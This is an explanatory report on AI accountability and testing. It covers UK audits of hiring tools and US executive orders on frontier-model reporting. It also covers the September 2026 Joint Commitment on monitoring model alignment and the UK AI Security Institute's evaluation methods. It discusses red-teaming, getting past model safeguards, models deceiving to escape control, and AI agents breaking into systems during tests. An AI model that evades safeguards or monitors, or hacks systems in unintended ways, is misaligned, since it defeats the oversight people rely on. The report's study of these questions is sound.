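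With that access, the ICO found problems that an impact ratio would not reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others collected far more personal information than they needed, including details taken from millions of social media and job site profiles, usually without the candidates' knowledge. Some suppliers tried to pass all legal responsibility to the employers using their tools. Many suppliers monitored accuracy and bias, but accuracy testing was lacking in some cases. The ICO also warned that a tool that is more accurate than chance isn't necessarily fair.

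Some suppliers guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone, and used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO concluded that guesses are not accurate enough for this. Wrong guesses can hide a real difference between groups. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% and 40%, and the supplier puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates become 56% and 44%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79. New York also bans inferred data from its audits. But some candidates decline to answer when asked directly, which is why so many of New York's audits have missing data.

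The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO later checked progress at some companies where serious risks remained. It also published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool (ICO, 2024).

These audits examined more than New York's did, but the obligation to undergo them was weaker, and a supplier with something to hide could presumably have refused. Each company received its own report, while the public version describes common themes, so a job applicant can't use it to check a particular tool. The ICO also did not measure whether hiring became fairer, so the fact that a company accepted a recommendation doesn't prove that it did.

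### Who is fit to audit?

ICO staff can visit only a few companies, so regular audits across an industry require private auditors. New York created demand for them without checking their competence. Its independence rule still lets the employer or vendor choose the auditor and switch to another the next year, which leaves a conflict of interest. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that judged whether tools "passed" its standards, sometimes when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which the auditor failed a tool, though clients may not publish failures.

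In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, called for independent audits of high-risk AI systems. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* treats accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information and give access, independent evaluators use both to test the system, and regulators or courts act on the findings. New York's law covers the testing, but it gives auditors no right of access and does not itself attach any consequence to a bad finding.

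NTIA also suggested that the federal government keep registries of high-risk AI systems in use, harmful incidents, and audits, and oversee certification where needed. A register of systems in use would help with null compliance, since a regulator could compare it with the audits to find missing ones. This would work only if employers could not also exempt themselves from the register.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that such policies would divert money from AI developers and engineers to auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they can adapt as the technology changes. In New York, employers paid for audits that often revealed little, which supports part of Omaar's objection. But few employers there published audits even when a law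 required some of them to, which counts against relying on voluntary action.

The UK government has treated auditing as an industry to develop. The 2021 roadmap from its advisory body CDEI proposed standards and a profession for AI assurance, the government's umbrella term for this kind of checking. Four years later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry, returned to the same problem. It set out four actions, listed in techUK's *One year on* (2026):

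- bring together a consortium to professionalise the market
- define the skills that auditors need
- work out what information companies should give their auditors
- set up a fund for new assurance methods, worth £11 million

In a 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, the minister Feryal Clark said the AI assurance market could be worth up to £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if barriers to adoption fall. This forecast doesn't measure the quality of audits, since the industry could grow even if it sold poor ones.

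BCS, the professional body for IT, now chairs the consortium. In September 2026, five years after the first roadmap, the consortium was still working to establish AI assurance as a profession. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, notes that people still disagree about what good assurance looks like.

The main argument against certifying auditors now is the uncertainty about how to do these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Anyone writing an exam for auditors would have to settle these questions, and the answers could become hard to change. Buyers might also trust a certificate more than the methods deserve. A fully qualified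 auditor who followed New York's rules exactly could still pool unrelated jobs, test the wrong cut-off and leave out the smallest groups.

One argument for certifying auditors is that employers can't easily tell a careful auditor from one who tests random numbers. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* supports a profession with a code of ethics, registration and certification. BCS would probably benefit from this, but the argument for a code is sound. A professional body doesn't need settled methods to expel an auditor who invents data, hides a financial interest or reports a pass when most of the data is missing. Certifying conduct first, and methods later as evidence accumulates, would avoid most of the objections to certification.

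Certifying firms is another option. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has orderly procedures, not that its hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, go further and propose that UKAS certify assurance firms against requirements that the UK's AI Security Institute would help to write. Their proposal is aimed at critical national infrastructure. For hiring software, someone would first have to decide which cut-off auditors should test, when they may pool employers' data, and what to do about applicants who don't state their race or sex.

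## The 2023 US order on testing the largest models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to give the US government the results of their safety tests. It did not bar them from releasing a model, however bad the results were. New York City's hiring law similarly lets an employer keep using a tool after publishing a bad impact ratio. But AI developers reported to officials in private, so the public learned less about their models than New York job applicants can learn about hiring tools.

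Three months before the order, seven companies had promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team models more powerful than any then on the market. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the tests were to cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. The order added a legal duty to report.

### What companies had to report

The White House order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines red-teaming as any structured search for a system's flaws, including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and ways to misuse the system.

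The duty to report applied to "dual-use foundation models". A model meets this definition if it learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works in many contexts, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model that someone could easily modify to do such tasks also counts. The order gives three examples:

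- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across many targets
- escaping human control through deception

A model counts as dual-use even if its developer has added safeguards. One that refuses every question about nerve agents is still dual-use if it could answer them with the safeguards removed. This is sensible because users find ways around safeguards, and a thief who copies the model can remove them. The definition means that developers need capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it usually does or what its safeguards allow.

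The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require companies that were developing these models, or intended to, to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model and how it was protected from theft, and how it performed in red-teaming. Companies also had to describe what they had done to improve those results.

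The order told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report results only from tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Suppose a company finds that novices using its model complete 12 of 20 steps in a laboratory procedure, and novices without it complete 9. The company must report this, but the order doesn't specify whether three extra steps are too many. A second company might test its model with written questions and report a score of 70%. Officials would learn something about both models, but they couldn't tell from these results which was more dangerous.

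### Why the order counted computing power

A company can't know whether a model is good at dangerous tasks until it has trained and tested the model. A regulator who wants to hear about training in advance needs a measure that exists beforehand. The order used the amount of computation, and set interim thresholds until the Commerce Department chose its own:

- 10²⁶ operations (additions, multiplications and the like) to train a model
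- 10²³ operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between its machines

A cluster at that limit would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs often achieve about 40% of that speed, so a month is more realistic.

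Developers can estimate a language model's total in advance. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
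|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Invented larger model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 102% |

Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. It also costs so much that a threshold this high exempts universities and small companies. A company that rents its computers leaves a record with the cloud provider, which makes the rule harder to evade.

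The table also illustrates the main objection to a fixed threshold, which is that it misses a growing number of capable models as better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the computation. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, or add a dangerous skill to an existing model with a little further training. Since late 2024 many models have also gained ability by doing more computation for each answer, but the order counted only the computation used in training.

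A threshold also covers harmless models. A very large model trained to predict the weather could exceed it without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

The lower biological threshold covered specialised models, which can be risky at a much smaller size. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, used about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological limit but only 1% of the general one. Commerce could also update the thresholds as technology changed. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide who should test and report, if someone keeps adjusting the threshold. But it is a poor measure of danger, and the order did not specify what should happen once tests had measured the danger directly. State legislatures later used the 10²⁶ figure in their own laws.

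### What agencies delivered before the revocation

NIST had 270 days for most of its tasks. Besides the red-teaming guidance, these tasks included a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, advice on secure software development, benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and help with test environments. The Department of Energy was to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Such tests often require secret knowledge.

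NIST finished the companion and the software advice in July 2024, but its guidance on dangerous capabilities took longer. It published only a second draft of its guide to managing the misuse of dual-use models in January 2025, days before the order ended. Companies therefore never had a common, final set of federal instructions for the tests they reported.

The order also led to rules for the government's own AI. These were stricter than the rules for companies, which only had to report their red-teaming results, even when a model did badly. In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-24-10, which covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions, have people outside the development team evaluate them, and monitor them in use. They had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's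 chief AI officer could grant waivers.

The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. Agencies still have to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and stop using systems that don't comply. But OMB gave them another year to comply and dropped separate requirements such as checking whether a system treats groups unequally.

The Commerce Department began collecting companies' reports in early 2024. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months, then answer the bureau's questions about safety tests. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised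 in its platform to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation.

The government did not publish the companies' reports, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained anything the companies had not already made public. By public estimates, every model released before the order was revoked was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the early information probably concerned plans and computing clusters.

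The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release, and it soon tested models from both companies jointly with its UK counterpart. These agreements didn't depend on the order and outlasted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for publishing results or cover every leading developer.

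### Classified tests and the order of June 2026

In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The centre kept testing models, and in September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

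On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop secret benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

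This trigger depends on what a model can do, which makes it better in one respect than a trigger based on computing power, because an efficient model could qualify however few operations its training took. But the trigger applies only to hacking, whereas the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and loss of control. Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training models on the test questions and keeps useful attack methods from criminals, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the benchmarks measure what officials think they do.

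Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

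The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that the government could miss risks if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. However, the Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so companies may feel they have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies.

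The companies and the White House agreed on the details on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, writes that the framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a Chinese developer would have had little reason to volunteer.

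Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch. Testing at that stage examines something close to what customers will use, but it comes late if the developer's staff have already been using the model for months. According to Nolan, the framework would limit employees' access during the review, which covers only the last few weeks of internal use before launch.

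The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. If outsiders can't read the criteria, the public can't tell whether the government is too lenient, and small companies can't tell whether they are being treated fairly.

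### A testing centre without a director or public reports

The June order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. NIST, which oversees CAISI, has only a consulting role in the framework, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with the main developers.

The centre was also losing its leaders. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

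Around the same time, the centre stopped publishing its findings on models, so the public can no longer see results like those on DeepSeek, and other researchers can't check its methods for mistakes. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Senator Budd's office asked two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing.

In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

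The same story reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about it.

Critics worry that politics could now influence technical findings about threats such as hacking and biological weapons. White House staff might soften or withhold a bad result to please the companies or to avoid contradicting the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff. A small office deep inside Commerce is easy to ignore, and the June order had already given most authority over testing to other agencies.

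Both predictions could come true, since a finding can reach the president quickly without reaching anyone else. The end of public reports strengthens the critics' case, because outsiders can no longer use published results to see whether the centre has stopped criticising US companies.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By September, AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. He called the commitment "morally binding".

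The Joint Commitment has four parts: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Companies agree to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring staff must have enough authority to act on what they find. They are supposed to make sure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

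Outside auditors then check whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, which is different from testing the model. For example, an auditor might plant 50 simulated break-ins by an AI agent and find that the company's monitoring catches 45 of them. That would be useful evidence about the monitoring, but it wouldn't show how often the real model tries to break in. An independent committee of the company's board reviews progress reports.

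The agreement lists no penalties for a company that breaks it. According to TechSpot, companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. New York's hiring law has small fines and compulsory publication, yet most employers in the Cornell study posted no audit. The Joint Commitment has no fines or compulsory publication, although six famous companies are much easier to watch than thousands of employers. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply. President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start.

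In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December it agreed the first deadlines with the six companies, set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
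|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee to check compliance |

These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for having the standards they will apply. Each company also writes its own standards, so a company with undemanding ones could pass an honest audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

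*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules on who may audit and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. The writer's profession would benefit, but New York's experience with auditors who tested random numbers supports the argument. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favourable to self-regulation. It considers the agreement in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered.

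Microsoft, which did not sign, went much further in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. It also calls on governments to set safety standards and pay for the expertise and secure facilities these tests need. For the United States, that would mean going beyond the 2023 order, which required only reports, and spending far more than $10 million a year.

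## The UK institute that tests models before release

Since early 2024, a UK government institute has tested some of the most advanced AI models before the public can use them. The companies that develop them take part voluntarily, because of a promise they made at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Microsoft now wants the law to require this kind of testing.

The UK invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley for the first global summit on AI safety. Before the summit, it encouraged the companies to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the summit, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a progress report by the institute's chair, Hogarth. The companies did not promise a set number of weeks for testing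 or agree to hold back a model that did badly.

The government then turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, barely five months old, into the AI Safety Institute. It changed the name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI, under either name). Hogarth lists four things the institute set out to test:

- misuse, meaning how far a model lowers the barriers for people who want to cause serious harm, above all with chemical or biological weapons or by hacking
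- effects on individuals and society
- what models can do when they act with little supervision, including copying themselves and deceiving people
- how well a model's safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and its mission is to give governments evidence about advanced AI. It can't fine a company or stop a release.

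### From a feared harm to a test

In October 2024 the institute described its method in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The method starts from a specific harm and works back to something a tester can measure. An invented example shows the steps:

| Step | What the testers decide |
|---|---|
| Risk model | A criminal with basic computing skills uses an AI model to break into a water company's network |
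| Capability | Finding and exploiting security flaws, over several steps, without expert help |
| Proxy task | 40 challenges on practice computers, each with a hidden piece of text (a "flag") that proves the model got in |
| Baseline | Computer science students and last year's best model attempt the same challenges |
| Elicitation | Engineers spend a week improving the model's instructions and tools, using 20 other challenges |
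| Scoring | One point per flag, with part marks for the stages along the way |
| Threshold | 24 points, which experts agreed beforehand would mean serious help to this criminal |

The risk model determines whether a score means anything. A model's score of 70% on a set of chemistry questions matters only if a lack of this knowledge is what stops would-be attackers. Finding out what stops them often takes secret information about real groups, which is one reason for a government to do this work. The risk model also affects the details of the test. If the feared attacker is a novice, the testers should write prompts as a novice would. The institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a poor score in one kind doesn't rule out danger in another.

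Testers use a proxy because attempting the real task would be dangerous or illegal. They need evidence that success on the proxy correlates with success in reality, and the institute relies partly on outside experts to provide it. In the example, no security staff watch the practice computers, so a model that finds 24 flags might still fail in an attack on a real water company.

The human baseline is easy to get wrong. Students given two hours, no internet access and no reward will find fewer flags than students given a week and a prize, so the same model will look more dangerous compared with the first group. The institute lists time, internet access, incentives and expertise among the choices testers have to make.

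Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, further training or computing time. A model might find 10 flags when the testers simply ask it to, and 18 once they let it run programs, read the error messages and try again. Reporting only the first figure would understate what a determined criminal could get from the model. The institute admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out the most a model can do.

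Testers can also overestimate a model. If they tune its instructions on the same 40 challenges they later score, some of the improvement will apply only to those 40, so the engineers in the example practise on 20 others. If testers spend a week on the new model but spent only an afternoon on last year's, part of the apparent progress between the two comes from the testers' extra work.

Flags are easy to score because the model either found the text or didn't. For open-ended questions, the institute has experts write a marking guide and a second language model apply it. The institute then checks that model's marks against those of human experts. Part marks are useful even when a model fails. If a model that used to stall at the second of seven stages now reaches the sixth, the testers have some warning that its successor may complete the task.

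The institute designs its tests before the model arrives because the company may be days from launch. Staff write down the method, the baselines, the scoring and the format of the final report, and reviewers approve them. This saves time and makes it harder for anyone to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results.

In 2024 the institute had only begun its last and least developed step, which was to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that indicates a potentially severe risk and should trigger action to reduce it. At a summit in Seoul that May, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting such thresholds.

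### Do cheap tests predict expensive ones?

Companies want answers quickly and experts are scarce, so the institute planned three tiers of testing:

| Tier | What testers do | Time | When they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting | First |
| 2 | Hand-made elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks | If tier 1 suggests a relevant jump in ability |
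| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes experiments with human participants | Several weeks | If tier 2 is worrying or the jump is large |

All three in sequence could take well over a month, while the US order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model.

The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and said nobody knew how well results from one tier could stand in for results from the next. Data from such a system won't settle this, because only the models that a tier flags go on to the next. Suppose tier 1 flags 6 of 20 models, and the later tiers confirm that 3 of the 6 are dangerous. The testers would know that half the alarms were false, but not whether tier 1 had missed any dangerous models among the other 14. To find out, they would have to spend weeks of expert time on models that look harmless, and a company about to launch one would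 probably object.

Tier 1 also involves little elicitation, so it tends to understate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Good tests also need more than the access customers get. The AI Security Institute asked for both the version of each model that the company plans to sell and a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. Without the "helpful only" version, testers can't easily tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. The institute also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk to the company's engineers and see the company's own results. In return, it offered strict secrecy, with a code name for each company and test. It also wanted companies to promise not to record its questions.

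To test safeguards, the AI Security Institute tries to get a finished model to give help it is supposed to refuse. The time and skill needed to succeed roughly indicate how many people could do the same. By the end of 2025 the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the expert time required rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Even so, in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack on the "best defended systems", according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

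### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the forerunner of CAISI, published the first detailed results of their joint pre-release tests. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November and the report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Each model was already on sale by then.

Both tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. For hacking, the US testers used 40 public challenges and the UK testers used 47, some of them private. The UK results below are for challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

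| | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK apprentice-level challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

Sonnet was slightly behind the best comparison model on the US set of challenges and ahead on the UK set, while o1 was ahead on the US set and behind on the UK set. The differences are small in absolute terms. On the US set, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the comparison model solved 14, a gap that one lucky attempt could close. o1's lead on the US set was clearer, because it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

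Sonnet completed 66% of the UK institute's software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best comparison model. When the US testers asked o1 to improve other machine-learning models, it scored 48%, against 49% for the best comparison model. In biology, human experts still did much better than the models on most research tasks, with the main exception of interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available methods got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases.

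The institutes described their access only as limited in time, and wrote that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. They called the findings preliminary and did not judge whether either model was safe to release. The o1 tests illustrate the elicitation problem. The version the testers received often made mistakes when using tools and formatting answers, so they rewrote its instructions and added ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

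### What had changed by 2026

The institute's tests had become much harder by the time it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Besides separate challenges, the testers used a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to the AI Security Institute.

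Three successes in ten can be enough for an attacker, who can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. However, the simulated network had no defenders trying to detect and block the attack, so the result applies most directly to small, poorly protected networks.

The AI Security Institute reported that models had moved from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones (which typically need ten years' experience) in 2025. Over about the same period, the models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

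Some measured progress depends on how much computation testers allow. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Scores from 2024 and 2026 are therefore comparable only if the testers gave both models similar limits or ran the older model again.

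### Should these tests decide what is safe?

The institute has always said that it does not certify models. In October 2024 it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for certification. A month later, in *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it never endorses a particular model as safe. The institute had tested 16 models by then, and Ilott and Leung described the results as a basis for governments to decide whether, when and how to intervene.

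The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies how AI and data affect society, had already argued that this was not enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), based on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation and safety, made three objections to relying on model tests:

- Companies can game them, for example by training a model on the test questions.
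- A small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version that millions of people later use.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a system, so a test of a model in a laboratory can't establish it.

The third and most fundamental objection is that testing a model doesn't reveal all the risks of the systems built on it. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, draws the same distinction between a model and a system. A system includes the user interface, the filters and the setting, and one model can be part of many systems with different risks. For example, if a test shows that a model can't help build a weapon, a hospital still doesn't know whether a triage tool built on that model will miss sepsis.

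But the objection has less force for the dangers UK AISI mainly tests for. A person who wants help with an attack needs only some way to reach the model, not a particular product. If testers find a dangerous skill, every product that gives users open access to the model is a possible problem. Not finding one is weaker evidence that those products are safe, and no evidence about ordinary errors in a bank or hospital.

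The institute also partly answered the point about versions by proposing to test models again after major updates, new tools or outside discoveries that let users get more from them. But it was considering doing most of its testing on earlier, similar versions to gain time. This would worsen the mismatch between the versions tested and the versions in use unless testers could show that the two were similar enough. The institute admitted that it did not yet know how to define "similar enough".

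Private test questions help keep a company from gaming the tests, as does its promise not to record them. Neither stops the company from choosing which model to submit.

Based on its criticisms, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to work with the regulators for health, finance and other sectors on testing products in use. It also called for legal powers to demand access to models and training data, and to block releases that appear too unsafe, as medicines regulators can. It noted that such regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, which exceeds UK AISI's budget, so companies might have to pay a levy.

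If tests can't establish whether a model is safe, a regulator that relies on them to block releases will sometimes block harmless models and approve harmful ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute could reply that medicines regulators also had imperfect methods at first, and that companies only started to produce good evidence when they needed it to sell their drugs. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, also warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone. A narrower power would avoid much of the difficulty. A regulator could delay a release when testers find a specific dangerous ability and the company hasn't shown that its safeguards contain it. Tests can provide evidence of a particular danger even though they can't show that a model is safe in general.

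The tests have been useful even without such powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, which companies can fix before customers use the models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings also go to national security officials and other countries. Common methods have been slower to develop. The international network of such institutes, set up in 2024, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (2026).

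### Seventeen days without new models

UK AISI relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and this was unreliable from the start. By May 2024, three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release, according to reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited. When developers did give access, UK AISI could usually only send the model questions through the same kind of connection customers use, and could not see the training data. Access had improved by November 2024, when the companies that had worked with UK AISI on testing included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

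On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

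US officials gave two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. The other reason, from a senior official, was that "they're American companies", which Stan (2026) also reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

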